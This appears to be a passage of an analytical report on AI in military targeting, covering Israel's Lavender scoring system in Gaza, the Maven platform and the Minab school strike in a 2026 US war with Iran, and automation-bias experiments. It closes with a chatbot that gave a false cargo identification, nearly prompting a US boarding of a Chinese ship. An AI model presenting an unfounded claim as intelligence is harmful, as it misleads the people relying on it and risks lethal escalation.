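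An intelligence service can reduce the harm by labelling such cases "unknown" until it learns what the enemy intended. That leaves fewer examples to train on, and the service may learn the enemy's intention very late. Israel learned how close Hamas had come to attacking on the earlier occasions only from intelligence it assessed after the attack.

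## Scoring people as targets in Gaza

Within weeks of the 7 October attack, Israel's army was relying on a program called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Lavender scores people, while a second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings to bomb. The Conversation recounts an earlier +972 report that said the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". The army disputes much of this.

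The officers said the army needed Lavender because its targeting policy had changed. In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after an officer had cross-checked the evidence against each man, and the list had a few dozen names. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The army could not cross-check the evidence against each of tens of thousands of junior fighters, and it didn't know who they were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

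### From phone habits to a place on a list

The officers say Lavender's training data include information on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The program learns which features these members share, looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

No list of Lavender's features is public. Abraham quotes examples of features from a 2021 guide that the commander of Unit 8200 wrote, under a pen name, about building such a machine. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

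If Lavender used features like these, the war would have made them less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 per cent of militants and 2 per cent of other people changed address often in peacetime. A record of frequent moves would then multiply the odds that someone was a militant by 20. Once the war had driven most people in Gaza from their homes, perhaps 90 per cent of militants and 85 per cent of everyone else would be moving often, and the same record would multiply the odds by only about 1.06. A model trained on peacetime data would still give it the old weight. One officer made a similar point about phones, which people kept losing or handing to relatives. Unit 8200 adjusted the algorithm in the first weeks, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), so it may have corrected for some of this.

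For about two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which an officer could do by listening to his voice. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when they went home, so that the air force could bomb the house.

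| Reported figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people flagged | Four of the six officers | People above the threshold at its most inclusive, most of them junior |
| 90% accuracy | Officers describing an internal check | Flagged people in the sample whom staff linked to Hamas |
| 20 seconds per target | One officer | Time spent confirming that the target was male |
| 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers | Bystanders the army would accept killing along with one junior militant in the first weeks |

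### The army's account

The IDF, Israel's military, told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It also said it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) says its rules forbid using Lavender or the Gospel as the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case. The IDF updated this statement in October 2026 without giving error rates.

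The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He credited it with identifying commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He may have been describing a different program. He also insisted that people make the final decisions, which is consistent with the IDF's statement. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris that compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

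The evidence that Israel had a scoring system is fairly good, but the evidence on how carefully people checked its results is weaker. The IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if the army broke its own rules. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) considers the reports of decisions made within seconds likely to be wrong. It cites a Washington Post investigation and attributes the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

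More soldiers have since come forward. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary film of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 soldiers, again anonymously. They conclude that killing civilians was deliberate policy. But some of these soldiers had already been sources for Abraham's articles, so the film does not independently confirm his reporting on Lavender.

### What 90 per cent accuracy leaves out

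Because staff checked only people whom Lavender had flagged, the 90 per cent figure measures precision, the share of flagged people who were militants. The sample of several hundred names gives a margin of error of only a few percentage points. The figure is also technically plausible. The Guardian cites pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 fighters in Hamas's military wing, and +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that military intelligence later listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. If Lavender was right about 90 per cent of 37,000 people, it wrongly flagged 3,700 of the roughly 2.25 million residents who were not militants, a false alarm rate of 0.16 per cent. The NSA's first random forest did about as well in its test, but almost everyone it flagged would have been innocent because couriers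 are much rarer than militants.

Still, 3,700 is a very large number of people to mark for bombing by mistake, and the real number was probably higher. Staff ran the check about two weeks into the war, while the figure of 37,000 comes from when the list was longest and the threshold was presumably lowest. They also seem to have checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries and a police force as well as a military wing.

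A strike can miss its target even when the name is correct. Suppose that each of three conditions holds 90 per cent of the time: the list is right, the tracked phone is still with its owner, and he is in the house when the bomb falls. Only the figure for the list comes from the officers. If the errors are independent, the strike hits the intended militant about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to another man, often his son or brother. If the sample check already counted these mistakes, the combined figure would be somewhat higher. Officers also described bombing houses when the target was not there.

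None of these rates covers the other people in a target's house. One officer described a militant at home with ten civilians, most likely women and children. Bombing that house would kill ten civilians even if Lavender had identified the militant correctly. The estimate that at least 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians therefore can't be used as an error rate for Lavender. It covers the whole war, and much of it may reflect the decision to bomb people at home and the number of bystanders the army was willing to kill.

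### How a loose label spreads

An officer who worked with the data scientists said they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig people out of rubble.

Wrong labels affect more people than those who are mislabelled, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people in Gaza make calls at all hours, travel to places that have just been bombed and are often in touch with ministry officials. Ten are militants, 300 are civil defence workers, and the other 690 are ambulance drivers, repair crews, reporters and volunteers. A model trained on correct labels would estimate a 1 per cent chance that someone with these habits is a militant. If the labels count civil defence workers as militants, the estimate rises to 31 per cent. All 1,000 people then get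 that score, including the 690 whom nobody had labelled, because their habits are the same.

More data would not fix this, because a larger sample with the same labels would give the same 31 per cent. Checking a sample might not reveal the problem either. Suppose staff examine 300 flagged people and mark 270 as correct, but 45 of the 270 are police officers or civil defence workers. The recorded precision would be 90 per cent, although only 225 of the 300 people, or 75 per cent, would be fighters.

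People had to decide who counted as a Hamas operative. One officer asked whether the term covered a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who left years ago. The answer changes both what the model learns and how many of its flags count as correct. The officers knew about this problem during the war. One said that when the army defined operatives more broadly, Lavender began flagging police and civil defence workers who posed no real danger to soldiers.

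### When the number of targets becomes the goal

The threshold moved because commanders wanted more targets. The same officer recalled superiors shouting at his team to bring more targets. On days when nobody's score was high enough to authorise a strike, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

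The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens to precision when an army lowers the threshold to get more names.

| Threshold | People flagged | Real militants among them | Precision of the whole list | Precision among the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | – |
| 80 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 88% | 80% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 25,500 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 80,000 | 29,500 | 37% | 10% |

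Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the number of targets, but 12,000 of the 20,000 new names are wrong, so the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 2,500 to 14,500. A commander who counts targets would still see this as success. Staff who had checked a sample at a threshold of 80 would have found a precision of 88 per cent, and officers might keep quoting that figure after the threshold changed. Before lowering the threshold, staff would need to check a sample drawn only from the names about to be added.

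Precision can also fall while the threshold stays the same. If the army strikes the people with the highest scores first, those who remain on the list have lower scores and are more often innocent. To keep up the same number of strikes a day, the army must then act on weaker evidence each week.

The number of targets is a proxy for damage to Hamas's ability to fight. It is attractive because a commander can get it the same evening, whereas finding out whether a dead man was a fighter may take months.

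Some evidence suggests that the pressure came from Israel's political leadership. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Halevi, the chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

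The figures only partly support Ben Daniel's argument that AI made bombing on this scale possible. The air force struck 750 targets a day in the first two days, before the army had approved Lavender's lists for general use, and about 410 a day over the following 33. AI more plausibly helped sustain the bombing after the existing lists ran out. The counts cover every kind of target, and no public data show how many came from Lavender or the Gospel. If the account of the cabinet meeting is accurate, Netanyahu would have wanted heavy bombing with or without a list.

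### What a 20-second check can catch

Checking that a target is male catches some mistakes, such as a phone that a militant has given to his wife. It misses a phone given to his son. The value of any such check depends on the share of wrong flags it catches, c, and the share of correct flags it rejects by mistake, r. If the list has precision p before the check, then afterwards

precision = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

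A list of 37,000 names with a precision of 90 per cent would include 3,700 people by mistake. If listening for a man's voice caught one in five of these mistakes and rejected no real militants, 2,960 people would remain on the list by mistake and precision would rise to 92 per cent. A fuller review that caught four in five, but also rejected 5 per cent of the real militants, would leave 740 and raise precision to 98 per cent.

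At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which is less than five weeks' work for 100 analysts. Wartime analysts have other work, and half an hour might not be enough to clear someone, but these figures suggest that longer checks were possible if given priority. One officer defended the priorities, saying that it was not worth investing time in a junior militant.

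Another officer, who had used Lavender, trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, and a program applies the same rule to everyone. That is a good reason to consult a score before approving a target, but it doesn't justify dropping the other checks. The program's rule also changed when someone under pressure moved the threshold.

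The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that, in Abraham's own report, officers had to examine the expected harm to civilians before a strike, in addition to the 20-second step. This prevented some attacks. One officer said that when the limit fell to five civilians, his team found it hard to strike at all because whole families were at home. But estimating how many bystanders a bomb will kill does not show whether the intended target is a militant, so this step could not catch a mistaken identity.

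The legal dispute is partly about how real these checks were. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with a German news site, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually, as that law requires.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

A longer check helps only if the people doing it are willing to overrule the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this willingness in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave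 an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. The algorithm or analyst was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

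Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, since half the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on machines than of whether they rely on them too much.

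In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent.

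Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent, but the original difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. In this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though relying on it would be sensible if it were true.

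According to the same study, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make unjustified distrust far more common than unjustified trust. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include participants whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

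People have died both when operators rejected correct automated identifications and when they relied on faulty ones. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2003 errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

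Cadets are not working analysts, and there seems to be no public experiment on people who approve targets for a living. Conditions were probably worse for independent judgement in Gaza than in either experiment. Participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, while the officers started with a name that Lavender had already flagged. The officers were also shouted at to approve more targets, unlike the participants. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people accept more bad advice from a system that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. A precision of 90 per cent could therefore make reviewers careless about the remaining tenth.

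An organisational failure may explain what the officers described better than automation bias does. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from this kind of failure, in which an army's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The officers said the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. Training individuals to be more sceptical would do little good under such an instruction.

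An army could easily test its human checks by mixing the records of people it knows to be civilians into the list awaiting approval, with no strike possible against them, and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approved 45 out of 50, they would be catching only a tenth of the wrong flags. The army could also have analysts record their own judgement of the evidence before they see the score, as the participants in both experiments did.

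## Old target data in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 with a target list compiled over decades, whereas Lavender scored people using fresh surveillance data. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. The official target database still listed the school as a naval facility. Many commentators blamed artificial intelligence, because the military was using Maven to select targets faster than in any earlier American war.

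### What Maven did in the war

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, puts about 179 data feeds on one digital map, according to Bateman and Manson. The feeds include drone video, intercepted signals and some public sources. An officer can click on a dot, take its coordinates and pass them on for a strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the platform to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

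Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson gives a more modest account, in which language models were speeding up the steps towards a decision, not finding targets in images. The military also struck roughly 1,000 targets that day, so the article may confuse the targets Claude suggested with those the military hit while using Maven.

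The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, but Klare reports that the White House count covers 38 days, which fits the other figures better.

| Period from 28 February | Targets struck | Account |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 or more | O'Connor; Bateman and Manson |
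| First 10 days | About 6,000 | Bateman and Manson |
| To 27 March | 7,800 | Bateman and Manson |
| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | Klare |

These figures imply that the pace fell to about 100 targets a day in mid-March and then rose to about 500, so they may not all measure the same thing. None of them shows how many targets came from Maven. Some targets were mobile launchers that the military found during the war, and others were buildings that had been on file for years.

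### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular military. The school's site was originally part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, relays a CNN report that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard. Newser adds that playground markings were visible from 2017 and that the school had put dozens of photographs of its pupils online.

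According to Newser, the United Nations says that missiles hit a school during classes and that most of the dead were girls aged 7 to 12. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A CNN report carried by KEYT cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Most other figures fall between these totals, such as 165 in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* and about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

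Israel denied involvement within days, and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said only that the United States was investigating (NPR, 2026). President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's inquiry. By 11 March, officials had told reporters of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. According to that finding, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates based on outdated intelligence.

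Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. An official told CNN that the military then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late November, so what follows relies mostly on unnamed officials.

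### How the database went wrong

The most specific account comes from a Los Angeles Times report, as summarised by The Decoder. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry.

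The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is replacing it with the more automated Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Old entries were already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when the target data used were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

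CNN's sources place more of the blame on commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to Xinhua's summary, both MIDB and MARS marked the Iranian data as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, and analysts were short of time. They updated the entries for missile launchers and aircraft first, because these posed the most direct danger to American forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were still out of date when the war began.

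The two accounts are compatible. The analyst's note described a change at this building, while the database warnings showed only that an entry was old. So commanders may not have known that the building was a school, but according to CNN's account they had good reason to know that nobody had checked.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Pictures from about 2019 would have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the playground markings. If that is right, the military already had pictures that contradicted its own database entry, so old photographs alone don't explain the mistake.

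American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Centcom carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Maven's first director, saw no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs in 2017.

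### Whether AI proposed the school

Public evidence does not establish whether an AI system proposed the school as a target. Centcom declined to comment when The Washington Post (2026) asked whether AI had played a role.

Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* consider it unlikely. The base was a fixed site, which the military would normally have chosen in advance from Centcom's long-standing list, and military lawyers would have examined the choice. People would then have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, using image-recognition software only if something seemed odd. On this account, the weakness of Maven's recognisers in unfamiliar terrain probably contributed little to the Minab strike. But these officials were describing only the usual procedure, and CNN's sources suggest that it broke down in February.

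Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports the opposite view, that AI was to blame because it used data from before the school opened. Even if that is right, a person reading the same entry could have made the same mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question. AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it can make existing failures worse by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgements.

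This is a more useful view of the case, but it makes AI's contribution harder to prove. Maven could have mattered even if it never ranked the school, for example if its speed encouraged commanders to plan more first-day targets than their staff could check. Establishing that would require the planning records, and the Pentagon would also have to disclose who approved the Minab entry, what they saw on the screen, and whether any software had scored or ranked it.

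### How faster selection multiplies old errors

Buildings seldom change use, but the changes add up. If 1 per cent of the buildings on a list change use each year, an entry that nobody has checked for t years is wrong with probability

1 − (0.99)ᵗ.

That is 1 per cent after one year and almost 10 per cent after ten. If the entry for a missile launcher is out of date, a strike usually wastes a missile on empty ground. An out-of-date entry for a building is more dangerous because the building is still there and may have different people in it. Updating the launcher entries first made military sense, but it left old data in the entries for fixed sites.

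Faster selection doesn't make any single entry less accurate. It raises the number of mistakes by raising the number of strikes, and it can do so disproportionately when the number of people who check stays the same. Suppose a share e of the entries is wrong and the staff can check K entries a day against recent pictures, catching every error among them. If the military acts on N entries a day, where N is greater than K, the number of mistaken strikes a day is

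e(N − K).

Suppose e is 1 per cent and K is 200. With 250 targets a day, the military makes a mistaken strike about once every two days. With 1,000 targets a day, it makes eight mistaken strikes a day. Mistakes increase sixteenfold when the number of targets quadruples because all the extra targets go unchecked.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does. He thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

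The same arithmetic is a reason not to infer too much from Minab. If only one entry in 1,000 were wrong, 1,000 strikes would still have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. A single disastrous strike could therefore come from an otherwise accurate list or from a bad one. With O'Connor's figure of 13,000 targets, that error rate would mean about 13 mistakes, and a rate of one in 100 would mean about 130. There is no public count of mistaken strikes to show which rate is closer to the truth.

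Speed does not have to have this effect, because analysts can use the time that software saves to check old entries. According to CNN, analysts in early 2026 were under pressure to produce more targets and used the time for that instead. The United States also chose the date of the attack, so it could have finished the checks first or attacked the unchecked buildings later.

### More automation as a remedy

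Some targeting experts favor more automation, according to the Los Angeles Times. They want the military to connect its separate databases and use software to compare each entry with public sources such as Google Maps. The software would pass any conflict to a person. Such a check would probably have worked at Minab, since the school was in business listings and had its own pictures online.

A check of this kind can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a list has 10,000 fixed targets, of which 100 have become civilian buildings. If the software flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, analysts receive 575 flags, of which 14 per cent are correct. If each target takes half an hour to examine, analysts need about 290 hours for the flagged targets, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole list.

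In this example, the check would still miss twenty civilian buildings, most likely in places that public maps cover poorly. An enemy could also exploit the check by listing a missile depot online as a clinic. The software should therefore send such mismatches to a person instead of removing the target from the list.

CNN reported that the military's databases already carried warnings that the entries were old, and commanders went ahead anyway. Another warning would do little good if an officer under pressure could dismiss it as easily. A stronger rule would block any strike on a fixed site until a named person had looked at a recent photograph and recorded what it showed.

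Lawfare argues that putting a human in the loop does not solve the problem, because of automation bias. Its example is the Vincennes, whose combat system it says mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues give a contradictory account, so the case does not support either side well. The reported failure at Minab was that people overrode the warning.

Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Pentagon has been moving away from human checks. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a database of records, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help a well-staffed office get through more cases, but it is a risky substitute for the people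 who would notice its mistakes.

### Counting strikes as success

Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the systems were built to generate as many valuable targets as possible and could not determine whether more strikes would achieve the war's aims.

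The 13,000 targets had not produced a decisive victory by November. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran's government had survived, with Khamenei's son now leading it. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

The number of targets struck becomes a less informative proxy as a campaign continues, because commanders normally hit the most valuable targets first. If each successive thousand were worth a fifth less than the one before, the last thousand of 13,000 targets would be worth 7 per cent as much as the first, and all 13,000 would be worth less than five times the first thousand. The danger to civilians would not fall in the same way, and might rise if the lower-priority targets are also the ones whose entries nobody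 has updated.

Feldstein's criticism of the counts is fair, but the evidence that leaders believed them is weaker. Officials may publish impressive numbers while using better measures in private. The strikes may also have weakened Iran, even though they did not end the war. More useful measures would be how many missiles Iran could still launch each week and how many ships were passing through the strait.

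This habit also predates AI. Bateman, who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalls that the Pentagon put too much faith in body counts in earlier wars. O'Connor notes that American leaders also complained of running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. Maven makes the mistake easier to repeat, because a commander can now produce a large number on the first day.

### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

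Palantir also says of Maven that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi tested such claims using records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The comparison covers Somalia, where Maven's recognition software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of this table is derived from them.

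| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 (14%) to about 31 of 153 (20%). If the true risk had not changed, a difference at least this large in that share would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

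Other changes could explain the rest. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

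The special forces in Somalia may also have made little use of the software at first, since Kraus reports that they disconnected it. Shabibi acknowledges most of these limits. According to the article, it is almost impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's part in civilian harm because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore don't show that Maven caused more deaths, but they do count against any confident claim that it reduced them. Neither Palantir's reply nor any published Pentagon figure provides evidence of a reduction.

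The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only cases that American forces have confirmed or for which it rates the reporting as fair. The comparison includes at least 104 deaths in just four years, so it appears to use reports with weaker support. The US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign. If the military is right, the deaths are too few for any comparison, but its count depends on its willingness to investigate and admit mistakes.

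The article opens with a case that shows more clearly how Maven can contribute to a death. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

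The software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in an accuracy test, but the detection could not show whether the men inside were a threat. If Barakat's account is true, a worse recogniser would have prevented the deaths, because nobody would have seen the vehicle.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that states have a responsibility to know whether they used AI in a strike. If the Pentagon recorded this, it could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, which would remove most of the doubts about the Somalia figures.

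## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. Officials called off the operation after discovering that the analyst behind the report had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

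Once an analyst has put a chatbot's sentences into a report, they look like sentences a person wrote, whereas the scores from Lavender and the NSA's random forest at least look like estimates.

### What the sources said and what is confirmed

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells an account that relies on four unnamed people familiar with the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

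A passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) shows that the four did not all describe the same things.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military planes were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
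| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unknown |

Accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports only that the information about the manifest came from there.

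No official has publicly confirmed or denied any of this. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). Europa Press obtained a similar statement, which adds that the department remains committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). Central Command did not immediately answer questions (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Beijing had not commented by 19 September.

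Letters from Congress have given the story more weight without adding evidence. Three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators relied on public reports and released nothing that independently establishes the incident. Two House Democrats, who also cited the press, wrote in October that the near miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026).

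The central claim is probably true, since four people described the same plan and the Pentagon did not deny it when given the chance, though that silence is weak evidence given a policy of never commenting. The danger of war is much harder to judge. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. That mistake, made without AI, led to a bitter diplomatic quarrel but no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than an agreed inspection in port, but no one knows by how much.

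### Why a language model names a cargo it cannot identify

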